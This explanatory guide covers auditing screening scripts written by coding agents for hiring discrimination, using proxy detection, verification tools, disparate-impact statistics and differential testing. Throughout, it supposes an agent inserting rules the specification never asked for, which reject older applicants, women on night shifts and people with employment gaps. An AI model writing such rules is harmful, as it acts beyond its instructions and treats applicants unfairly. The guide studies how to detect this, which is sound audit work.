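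The guarantee covers every possible model, but an auditor can try only a few, and an untried one might predict sex more accurately. The test also requires data on the protected attribute. The example spreadsheet has no column for ethnicity, so testing R4 would require another source, such as census figures for each postcode. The test doesn't distinguish R1 from R3, because years of experience also predict age.

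### Proxies inside a calculation

A field can be a strong proxy without doing any harm. Suppose the script checks that the graduation year is later than 1900 to catch typing errors. It reads a proxy for age, but the check has the same result for almost everyone. The opposite can happen too. A script might calculate

```python
idle = 2026 - a["graduation_year"] - a["years_experience"]
```

and reject people for whom `idle` is large. This is roughly the number of years since graduation that someone has spent out of work, and it may reveal much more about sex than either field does separately. No list of column names would include it.

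*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) deals with both cases by examining the program's intermediate results instead of its input fields. Under its definition, a program uses a proxy if some intermediate result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and causally influences the output. The 1900 check doesn't count because it has almost no association with age, but the calculation of `idle` might well count.

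*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes an algorithm, ProxyDetect, that checks every sub-expression in a program. It uses a sample of people to estimate how strongly each sub-expression is associated with a protected attribute and how much it influences the program's output. It then reports the sub-expressions that exceed user-set thresholds for both.

For R5, the expression is `a["longest_gap_months"] > 12`. With the figures above, it is true for 20% of women and 5% of men, a difference of 15 percentage points. One way to measure its influence is to replace each applicant's answer with that of another applicant chosen at random and see how often the decision changes. If there are equal numbers of women and men, 12.5% of all applicants have a long gap, and two random applicants have different answers with probability

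2 × 0.125 × 0.875 ≈ 0.22.

The change matters only for people who pass the other five rules. If 40% of applicants pass those rules, regardless of their gaps, the decision changes for about 9% of all applicants. An auditor who set the thresholds at 10 percentage points for association and 5% for influence would flag R5.

ProxyDetect checks every sub-expression, but it can miss bias that is spread across many of them. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* acknowledges that many different proxies with weak influence may together have a strong influence. ProxyDetect could therefore miss a script that deducts a point for each of ten weak signs of age. The thresholds also don't show whether the job justifies the rule, so an auditor still has to judge each expression the algorithm reports.

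### Proofs about whole groups

Noninterference concerns one applicant at a time. Formal verification can also prove statements about groups, for example that women pass at least 80% as often as men. Such a proof needs the program's code and a population model, which describes how likely each combination of fields is among the applicants the program will screen (*Fairness as a Program Property*, 2016).

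FairSquare, the tool in *Quantifying Program Bias*, treats the applicants a program passes as a region in the space of all possible applicants. The chance of passing is the volume of that region, weighted by the population model, and FairSquare calculates it in steps using a solver. It verified one decision tree in under two seconds, with 14 solver calls. For another tree, with a more complicated population model, it had produced no answer after 900 seconds.

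The result depends heavily on the population model, as the unfair decision trees showed. To verify R4, someone has to specify how ethnicity varies by postcode. *Fairness as a Program Property* suggests that a government agency could publish a model based on census data and require companies to measure their programs against it. This would stop companies from choosing a population model that makes their programs look fair. But the people who apply for a support job aren't a random sample of the census, so a script could pass when tested against the official model and still treat actual applicants unequally.

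*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduces VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model and runs the program on them until the chance of a wrong answer is very small. FairSquare's answers, by contrast, are never wrong. VeriFair is a test, since it runs the code, but an auditor can use it when an exact proof takes too long. Like FairSquare, it can't correct a population model that doesn't match the real applicants.

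### Language models as reviewers

Few companies have staff who can write a population model, but anyone can paste a script into a chatbot and ask whether it is fair. The accuracy of the answers varied between studies. Bui and colleagues asked models which input fields influenced a program's result, using 126 programs that one researcher had labeled. Gemma 3 27B matched the labels in 98% of cases, and four other models matched them in 92% to 97%. Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of 200 programs contained bias, and it was right about 68% of them.

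The two studies gave the models different tasks. Bui and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and list fields, which requires no opinion about fairness. Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a verdict on several attributes at once and told it to start with the answer, so it couldn't reason first. The programs and models were different too, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. The 98% also probably slightly overstates Gemma's accuracy, because it comes from a small sample, with two errors, and Bui and colleagues chose Gemma because it did best on that sample.

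It is safer for an auditor to ask the model for the fields that influence each decision, with line numbers, and check those fields against a written list. Bui and colleagues suggest a similar check before companies deploy generated code. If the check finds a sensitive field, the user gets a warning and can ask for a new version that avoids the field by name.

Rabbi and colleagues built a system that checks and rewrites code automatically. Before any code exists, their Fairness Monitor Agent reads the specification and sorts the available fields into required and restricted, restricting every field that the task doesn't clearly need. They reason that leaving out a useful field causes a visible malfunction, which later steps can repair, while including a demographic field by mistake causes bias in code that appears to work.

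A developer agent then writes the program. One reviewer checks that it works, and another looks for conditions that use a restricted field or omit a required one. A repair agent rewrites the whole function, and the cycle repeats up to three times. None of the agents receives swap-test results.

With GPT-3.5 in every role, the share of biased programs fell from 48.40% to 16.91%, a reduction of 65.1%. Use of the relevant fields also improved. But each task was run only once, and the baseline is debatable. In the abstract, the baseline is a developer agent alone, but according to the discussion, that agent already had the list of required and restricted fields. The 65.1% therefore measures only the effect of reviewing and rewriting. The reduction would be 53% or 72% if the baseline were GPT-3.5's score without the system in one of Rabbi and colleagues' other experiments.

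The percentages correspond to 58 programs out of 343 that were still biased, 57 of them by employment status. Rabbi and colleagues think the reviewer accepts employment status because it is related to income, so the reviewer shares the assumption that led the developer to use it. Some of these programs may be correct, because employment status is a legitimate criterion for some benefits.

Restricting every field by default could help with proxies, although Rabbi and colleagues didn't test this. The example company's specification mentions experience and a certificate but not graduation dates, so a list of permitted fields would exclude graduation year and expose R3, even if nobody had thought of it as a proxy for age. The list would expose R6 for the same reason. It would help less with R4 and R5, because a reviewer could reasonably decide that "on site" requires a postcode and "steady work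 history" requires the length of a gap.

### Criteria that are not in the code

Some scripts contain a rule about a protected attribute without containing its name, or keep the rule somewhere else entirely:

| Line of code | Why a scan can miss the rule |
|---|---|
| `if row[2] == "F":` | it selects the column by position |
| `if "maternity" in a["cover_letter"]:` | it searches free text |
| `if area_score(a["postcode"]) < 40:` | the scores are in an outside table or service |
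| `if model.predict([fields])[0] == 0:` | the criteria are in the weights of a trained model |
| `if ask_llm(a["cover_letter"]) == "weak":` | a language model makes the judgement |

The first two lines are the easiest to deal with. An auditor who has the spreadsheet's header can see that column 2 (the third column, since Python counts from zero) is gender. A list of column names won't reveal that the script searches free text for "maternity", so the auditor can also list every word or pattern the script searches for.

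A table stored outside the script can affect its decisions, so the auditor needs a copy of the table too. If the scores come from a web service, the provider can change them at any time, even though the script stays the same.

Trained models and language models are harder to check by reading code. A scan can show which fields the script passes to a model, and so whether gender is one of them. In a simple model with one weight per field, the auditor can also read the weight on gender. But a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, may spread the effect of gender over hundreds of conditions, and nobody can read a large language model's criteria from its weights. The scan can still list the lines that call these models, so the auditor knows which parts of the script need swap tests.

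## What does the disparate-impact ratio show, and when does it mislead?

To find out whether R5, the limit on employment gaps, turns away more women than men, an auditor has to run the script on applicants whose sex the company has recorded and compare how often women and men pass. Reading the code or swapping genders doesn't reveal this.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

If a script passes *k*<sub>g</sub> of the *n*<sub>g</sub> applicants in group *g*, the group's selection rate and impact ratio are

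*s*<sub>g</sub> = *k*<sub>g</sub> / *n*<sub>g</sub>

*r*<sub>g</sub> = *s*<sub>g</sub> / *s*<sub>max</sub>,

where *s*<sub>max</sub> is the selection rate of the group that does best. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to the example company, and the script passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

In August 1978, the EEOC and three other US federal agencies set a benchmark for this ratio, known as the four-fifths rule (*Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 1978; codified text in EEOC, 2024). The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. In an example from the questions and answers in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection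 Guidelines*, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three groups have ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants.

The rule may not stay in the federal regulations for long. In October 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its Guidelines, probably including those on identifying adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The arithmetic will be useful to auditors either way.

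The Guidelines don't cover age, but an auditor can still calculate the ratio for age groups to measure the effect of R3. The result depends heavily on how the auditor divides the ages. Suppose 100 applicants are over 40. Ninety of them graduated in 2000 or later and pass at the same 40% rate as younger applicants, while R3 rejects the other ten. The over-40s then have a selection rate of 36% and a ratio of 0.9, which looks fine. If the auditor instead compares the ten oldest applicants with everyone else, the ratio is zero.

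### Is the gap larger than chance?

The example script always gives the same record the same answer, so the ratio of 0.75 is exact for these 1,000 applicants. But the ratio depends on who happened to apply, so a significance test can help the auditor judge whether the script would also pass women at a lower rate next month.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard *z*-test for this. It starts from the selection rate of both groups together,

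*p̂* = (*k*<sub>m</sub> + *k*<sub>w</sub>) / (*n*<sub>m</sub> + *n*<sub>w</sub>),

and divides the gap between the groups by the amount of variation to expect if they had the same underlying rate:

*z* = (*s*<sub>m</sub> − *s*<sub>w</sub>) / √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*<sub>m</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>w</sub>)).

For the example company, *p̂* is 350/1,000 = 0.35. The denominator is √(0.35 × 0.65 × 2/500) ≈ 0.030, so *z* is about 3.3. If the underlying rates were equal, *z* would be at least 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and at least 3.3 about 0.1% of the time.

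The ratio and the test can disagree, as these three pools show:

| Applicants in each group | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 5,000 | 40% | 34% | 0.85 | 6.2 |

The second pool fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The third pool passes the rule even though its gap is almost certainly real, and 300 more women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's.

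Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The EEOC also suggests checking whether hiring one different person would reverse the result. For example, if an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate (20% against 18.75%). The agencies wouldn't normally act in such a case.

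A high *z* shows only that the underlying rates probably differ. It doesn't show that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

*r* × exp(±1.96 √((1 − *s*<sub>w</sub>)/*k*<sub>w</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>m</sub>)/*k*<sub>m</sub>)).

For the pool of 500 men and 500 women, this interval runs from 0.63 to 0.89. The auditor can therefore be confident that the script passes women less often, but a second pool of the same size could well meet the four-fifths rule. When very few people pass, these formulas become unreliable, and an exact method such as Fisher's test is better.

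### Which rule causes the gap?

A ratio for the whole script doesn't identify the decisions or factors behind it, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out. With a short script, the auditor can find the responsible rule by removing one at a time. The first step is to put the six conditions in a dictionary called `RULES`, each as a function that returns true if the applicant satisfies it. The auditor should check that this version gives every applicant the same answer as the original, and can then run:

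```python
def rate(group, skip=None):
    kept = [a for a in group
            if all(ok(a) for name, ok in RULES.items() if name != skip)]
    return len(kept) / len(group)

for skip in [None, *RULES]:
    m, w = rate(men, skip), rate(women, skip)
    print(skip, m, w, min(m, w) / max(m, w))
```

Suppose the results for R5 and R6 are:

| Rule removed | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
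|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.750 |
| R5 | 210 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.952 |
| R6 | 200 of 500 | 151 of 500 | 0.755 |

R5 accounts for almost the whole gap. It rejects 50 women and 10 men who satisfy every other rule. Without it, the rates are 42% and 40%, a difference that could easily be chance (*z* ≈ 0.6).

Removing R6, the only rule that reads gender, barely changes the ratio because only one woman in this pool applied for nights and met all the other criteria. No analysis of group rates could distinguish her rejection from ordinary variation, but swapping the gender on her record exposes the rule. The ratio would reveal R6 in a pool where more women applied for nights. If half of the 151 women had done so, about 75 would have passed, and the ratio would have been 0.38.

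Removing one rule at a time can miss the effect of rules that overlap. Suppose the agent had also written a rule against anyone who was out of work for most of the past three years, and it rejected the same 50 women as R5. Removing either rule alone would change nothing, because the other would still reject them. The auditor should also test removing rules in combination. Six rules have only 64 combinations, which a laptop can run on 1,000 applicants almost instantly.

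Another method is to count each group after every step of the program. On the same pool, this might give:

| After | Men left | Women left | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |
| R1 | 400 | 390 | 49.4% |
| R2 | 320 | 315 | 49.6% |
| R3 | 290 | 290 | 50.0% |
| R4 | 210 | 201 | 48.9% |
| R5 | 200 | 151 | 43.0% |
| R6 | 200 | 150 | 42.9% |

The drop at R5 is easy to see. These counts depend on the order of the rules, since someone who fails both R4 and R5 is counted only under R4.

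Step-by-step counts are useful for catching losses outside the screening rules. Agents often clean a table before they filter it, for example by deleting every row with a blank cell. If women leave the employment-gap column blank more often than men, this step removes a larger share of the women before R1 runs. The auditor wouldn't find this loss by removing the six rules in turn. The open-source library mlinspect automates these counts for Python data-preparation code by comparing the groups' shares before and after each operation.

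Finding the cause of a gap doesn't always make it possible to close it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes a method that attributes a group disparity to individual decisions and the factors behind them. Correcting for those factors substantially improved the impact ratio but did not bring the groups to parity, because the fields that measured merit were correlated with group membership. In the example script, R1 could leave a gap between age groups for the same reason.

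### Counting rejections instead

The four-fifths rule compares pass rates, so it can miss a large difference in failure rates. The EEOC gives the example of a ban on applicants with an arrest record. If the ban disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the ban as having an adverse impact.

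*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticises the ratio because, among other reasons, its value changes if the formula counts "no" decisions instead of "yes" decisions, even though the decisions are the same.

This matters most for scripts that award points, because someone has to choose the cut-off. Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, and that women's scores are lower on average by 0.3 standard deviations. The cut-off then determines both ratios:

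| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 1.05 |

The gap in scores between men and women is the same in all three rows, but the impact ratio changes with the cut-off. The script passes the four-fifths rule with a lenient cut-off, even though it rejects women 63% more often than men, and fails badly with a strict one that rejects almost everyone of either sex. A company could therefore improve its ratio just by lowering the cut-off.

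*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) accounts for this by trying several cut-offs. A language model rated job candidates from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the ratio as if candidates needed a 3, a 4 or a 5 to advance. With a cut-off of 3, they found near parity between the sexes and between racial groups. That is weak evidence that the model rates the groups alike, because very few candidates scored below 3. An auditor should report the ratio at the cut-off the company actually uses and also compare the groups' score distributions.

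### Combining several jobs

A company may use one script for several jobs and report a single ratio for all of them. This can hide large differences:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

If women's disparate-impact ratio is 0.6 in job A and men's is 0.6 in job B, the ratio for both jobs combined can show no disparity.

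Combining results from different jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose a script passes 60% of both men and women for job A, and 20% of both for job B. If 80 men and 20 women apply for A, and 20 men and 80 women apply for B, then 52 of the 100 men pass but only 28 of the 100 women. The combined ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

Bommasani and colleagues found masking in real hiring data. They obtained 4,197,168 applications from pymetrics, whose screening software served 156 employers. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a separate model for each role turned the results into a score. Anyone who scored below 0.5 received a "do not recommend", which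 the researchers treat as a rejection because employers were unlikely to look at those applications.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and white applicants, is 0.90, well above four fifths, and earlier research by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion. But when the researchers analysed each position separately, as US guidelines do, 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

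Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance. To limit these false alarms, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the *m* positions from smallest to largest by *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the underlying rates were equal. It then finds the last position whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its rank, and keeps that position and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions it keeps should be false alarms. Without the correction, the share with an adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%.

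In the paper, 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the software discriminated against their group, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* and Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* both report the first figure, rounded to 26%, as a share of applicants rather than applications. If the software had recommended applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced.

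In the paper's data, large gaps in some positions seem more likely to have been diluted by small gaps in many others than to have cancelled out as in the table above. If they had cancelled out, many positions should have had an adverse impact on white applicants, but only 0.5% did. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave HRD a slightly different account, saying they found roughly the pattern of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Even grouping positions by broad occupation hid most of the problem, with ratios below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering.

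About 60% of the study's applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported theirs, so they could check only 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They expect this made them underestimate total adverse impact. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have worked equally well.

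The same data show a kind of harm that no impact ratio measures. Four percent of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. Generated scripts could also shut out the same applicants repeatedly if an agent writes R5 into the script for every job. Those people would then fail everywhere, even if each script had an acceptable ratio.

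### Who is in the pool?

If a company has too few past applicants, an auditor can invent some, but the ratio will depend on how the auditor assumes the fields are related. Without R5, the example script passes 42% of men and 40% of women. If the auditor gives one in eight men and one in eight women a long employment gap, regardless of their other fields, R5 lowers these rates to about 37% and 35%. The ratio stays at 0.95, so R5 seems harmless, but the ratio was 0.75 in the pool where long gaps were much more common among women.

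An invented pool can have the correct share of long gaps for each sex and still give a misleading ratio. Suppose 20% of women have a long gap in each of two invented pools. In the first, these women are as experienced as everyone else, so R5 rejects many who would otherwise have passed. In the second, most of them have less than three years' experience and would fail R1 anyway, so R5 makes little difference. The auditor therefore needs the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of fields occurs. Few auditors know it, but they can calculate the ratio under several plausible assumptions and report the range.

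Data from real applicants can mislead too, because they cover only the people who applied. Suppose that 100 of the 500 women and 25 of the 500 men have gaps of more than twelve months. If the company mentions the limit in its job advert, these 125 people may not apply. The script would then shortlist the same 200 men and 150 women as before, but from a pool of 475 men and 400 women. The ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.89 and *z* would fall to 1.4, so the script would now pass both tests.

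The Guidelines address this problem by allowing that a small difference in selection rates may still amount to adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. They also address the opposite problem. If a recruitment drive attracts many women who lack the certificate, the women's selection rate will fall even though the script hasn't changed, and under the Guidelines the agencies may then disregard a large gap.

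An alternative is to compare the people selected with some wider population, but someone has to choose which one. Watkins and colleagues give the example of firefighters who serve Brooklyn and come from all over New York City. The share of women among them could be compared with the share in Brooklyn's population or in the whole city's. Some US cases have failed because the comparison group was too broad.

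### Estimating missing ethnicity

Without a column for ethnicity, the auditor can't directly calculate R4's effect on ethnic groups. Asking applicants is the best solution, but many decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported race and didn't try to fill in missing answers.

A common method in the US, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's ethnicity from their surname and address. For each group *g*, it calculates

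P(*g* | surname, area) ∝ P(*g* | surname) × P(area | *g*),

and scales the results so that they add up to 1. About 75% of Americans called Jefferson are Black. Suppose that a particular Jefferson lives in an area that is home to 0.1% of the country's Black population and 0.3% of everyone else. The two products, 0.75 × 0.1 and 0.25 × 0.3, are equal, so the estimated probability that this person is Black falls to 50%. The formula assumes that among people of the same ethnicity, surnames have no connection with where they live.

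The auditor can assign everyone to their most likely group, or count the person above as half a Black applicant and half an applicant of another group. Both approaches can go badly wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the auditor has only postcodes. There are 500 white and 500 Black applicants, and 60% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants live in R4's listed postcodes. The auditor knows how many people of each group live inside and outside the list, but not who they are. The table shows the estimated ratios for two scripts. One applies only R4, and the other ignores postcodes but reads ethnicity directly, passing 40% of white and 20% of Black applicants in every area:

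| Script | True ratio | Ratio with most likely group | Ratio with fractional counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| reads ethnicity | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

If the auditor assigns each applicant the most likely group for their postcode, everyone inside the list counts as white and everyone outside as Black, so R4 seems to reject every Black applicant. Fractional counts give the correct answer for R4 because R4, like the estimate, uses only the postcode. They fail on the second script, which treats Black and white neighbours differently, because neighbours with the same postcode get the same fractions. The estimate therefore shows almost none of the direct discrimination. Adding surnames would reduce these errors but probably not eliminate them. If some applicants have reported their ethnicity, the auditor should run the method on them first and compare the estimated ratio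 with the true one.

### A rough screen or a definition of fairness?

Watkins and colleagues argue more broadly that computer scientists took the four-fifths rule, one regulatory guideline, renamed it "disparate impact" and built it into fairness software as if it were the legal concept. Courts assess disparate impact in several stages, which include choosing a comparison population and hearing the employer's justification. The ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and courts give more weight to significance tests.

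The software version that Watkins and colleagues criticise also changed the comparison group. The Guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, while the software compares it with the majority group's rate. If white applicants are the majority and a script passes 60% of Asian, 50% of white and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.9 by the software's method but 0.75 by the Guidelines' method.

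The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb for directing attention to serious discrepancies. The agencies never claimed that it defined discrimination, and the EEOC denies that it allows discrimination of up to 20%. The EEOC doesn't rely mainly on significance tests because they often miss real differences in small samples.

A calculation supports the EEOC on this point but also shows a drawback of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a script passes 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run, and 50 of each apply. The rule would flag the script in nearly 60% of such pools, and the *z*-test would flag it in under 20%. But if the long-run rate were 40% for both sexes, the rule would still flag the script for one sex or the other in about a third of pools, compared with about 5% for the test.

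The rule is therefore a reasonable first check for a small employer, if someone investigates before drawing conclusions. Passing it is a poor reason to stop investigating, especially when a script has screened thousands of people and anyone can remove one of its rules and rerun it. Auditors should publish the number of applicants and the number who passed for each group and job. In the example, readers can calculate the ratio, the interval and *z* from four numbers (500, 500, 200 and 150), but they can't recover those numbers from the ratio of 0.75.

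## Can several versions written from one specification expose a biased rule?

If the example company's agent writes the script again, the new version may leave out R3. An auditor who runs both versions on the same applicants will then get different results for some older applicants, and can trace the difference to R3. The auditor doesn't have to suspect an age rule in advance or decide which fields to swap. But if both versions contain R3, they will reject the same people and the comparison won't expose it.

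### Testing by disagreement

Testers call this method differential testing. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, explained it using compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. A tester can generate millions of small programs, but nobody has time to work out what each one should print, so the tester gives the same program to several compilers. If one compiler produces a different result, it may have a bug. Like a swap test, differential testing doesn't require knowing the correct output, but it runs several scripts on one record instead of one script on two records.

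Some of McKeeman's advice applies to screening scripts. Random strings of characters are poor tests because a compiler rejects them at the first stage and never runs the rest of its code. An invented applicant without a certificate is a poor test for the same reason, since every version will reject that person. McKeeman also counts a crash as a finding, because crashing is never the right answer. If the spreadsheet stores a missing graduation year as `None`, the example script crashes at R3 on an applicant with no degree, because Python can't compare `None` with 2000. A version without R3 would keep running, so a crash in only some versions counts as a disagreement.

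McKeeman warns about false positives too. The C standard leaves some choices to each compiler, so two compilers can give different results and both be correct. A phrase like "a steady work history" leaves much more open to interpretation.

### Five versions of the example script

Suppose the agent writes the script five times. Each time it starts a new session in an empty folder, so that it can't copy its earlier work. Version 1 is the example script. The following function runs all the versions on every applicant and groups the disagreements by how each version voted:

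```python
def disagreements(versions, applicants):
    found = {}
    for a in applicants:
        votes = tuple(passes(a) for passes in versions)
        if len(set(votes)) > 1:
            found.setdefault(votes, []).append(a)
    return found
```

In a new pool of 1,000 applicants, the versions disagree on 60. Applicants over 45 make up 30% of the pool, so about 18 of the 60 would be over 45 if the disagreements were unrelated to age. The actual number is 48. The standard deviation of this count is √(60 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.5, so an excess of 30 is far too large to be due to chance.

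The votes fall into two patterns, which turn out to have three causes:

| Votes | Applicants | Over 45 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| only version 1 rejects | 46 | 46 | R3 |
| only version 1 rejects | 3 | 0 | R6 |
| only version 3 rejects | 11 | 2 | asks for more than three years' experience |

To find these causes, the auditor can use another of McKeeman's steps and shrink a test to the shortest form that still shows the difference. The auditor takes one of the 60 applicants and a second person whom all five versions pass, then copies the second person's values into the first record one field at a time. The auditor keeps each change if the versions still disagree and undoes it if they agree. For the 46 older applicants, the auditor has to undo only the change to graduation year, which points to R3. For the three applicants whom R6 rejects, the auditor has to undo the changes to both gender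 and shift. It is best to repeat the process with several second people, because if the second person were a woman who applied for the day shift, the two records would have the same gender and only the shift would appear to matter.

A breakdown by sex would probably have missed R6, which accounts for only three of the 60 disagreements, so the auditor also has to trace the rare disagreements.

The expected figure of 18 may be too low, because the versions can differ only on applicants whom at least one of them passes, and older applicants are more likely to have three years' experience. If half of the applicants passed by at least one version are over 45, the expected number is 30. The observed 48 would still be more than four standard deviations too high, but a smaller excess could disappear. The auditor should therefore calculate each group's expected share from the applicants passed by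 at least one version, not from the whole pool.

When versions disagree, the auditor has to check each rule against the specification, because the disagreement doesn't show which version is right. Here, four versions lack R3 and one contains it, but if the agent had written R3 into four of them, the one without it would have been the fairest. Nothing in the specification supports R3 or R6, and version 3 misreads "three years' experience", which should include someone with exactly three.

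### Rules that the specification invites

R4 and R5 are missing from the table because all five versions contain them, with the same postcodes and the same twelve-month limit. The identical postcode lists are somewhat surprising. The identical gap limit is less so, because a year is an obvious round number and the phrase "steady work history" next to a column of employment gaps strongly suggests such a rule. Richter and Papadakis found that coding models often misread a vague task in the same way each time.

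The comparison would have been more useful if the versions had chosen different limits. Suppose three versions reject gaps of more than 12 months, one rejects gaps of more than 6, and one rejects only gaps of more than 24. They would disagree about every applicant who meets the other criteria and has a gap of between 6 and 24 months, and more of these applicants would probably be women than men. No version would contain a bug in the usual sense, since the specification allows all three limits. But the auditor would learn that the phrase has several readings, that the choice between them affects women more, and that the company needs to say which one it meant. All the versions would still reject people with gaps of more than 24 months, so the comparison would reveal nothing about the applicants with the longest career breaks.

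Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several separately written versions have the same fault. An ambiguous specification can cause one if every version implements the same discriminatory reading of it. A clear specification can also cause one if it requires something discriminatory.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Much of the evidence on common-mode failures comes from N-version programming, which uses several versions in operation instead of only in testing. All the versions run on every input, and the majority decides the output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a majority fails with probability

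3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three times in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and explains that its cost confined it mostly to safety-critical systems, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with them again.

The promised reliability depends on independence, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then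 ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the 241 outputs each produced per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on some inputs. Knight and Leveson had expected people to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

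Ambiguity can't explain much of this, because Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove problems found in an earlier experiment. They also answered questions by email and told all the programmers if a question exposed a general flaw. The example company's specification hasn't been revised or clarified in this way, so ambiguity gives its versions another reason to share faults.

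Knight and Leveson also criticised a proposal to test software by writing two versions of a program, running both on many inputs, and assuming that the output is correct whenever they agree. An auditor who clears a screening script because five versions agree makes the same assumption.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Forty years later, another group repeated the experiment with coding agents.

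### Coding agents in place of students

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each model wrote one version in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 versions passed the 200 entry tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million random inputs.

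The other 21 versions often failed on the same inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Using different companies' agents didn't prevent this overlap. Ron and colleagues examined 158 pairs of versions that came from different agent systems and had both failed at least once. In 87 pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

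Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the task requires the smallest circle that encloses three points, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. A less common fault occurred because the specification was ambiguous about which of two ways to measure an angle. Ron and colleagues suggest that researchers could use shared faults to find ambiguous passages in a specification automatically.

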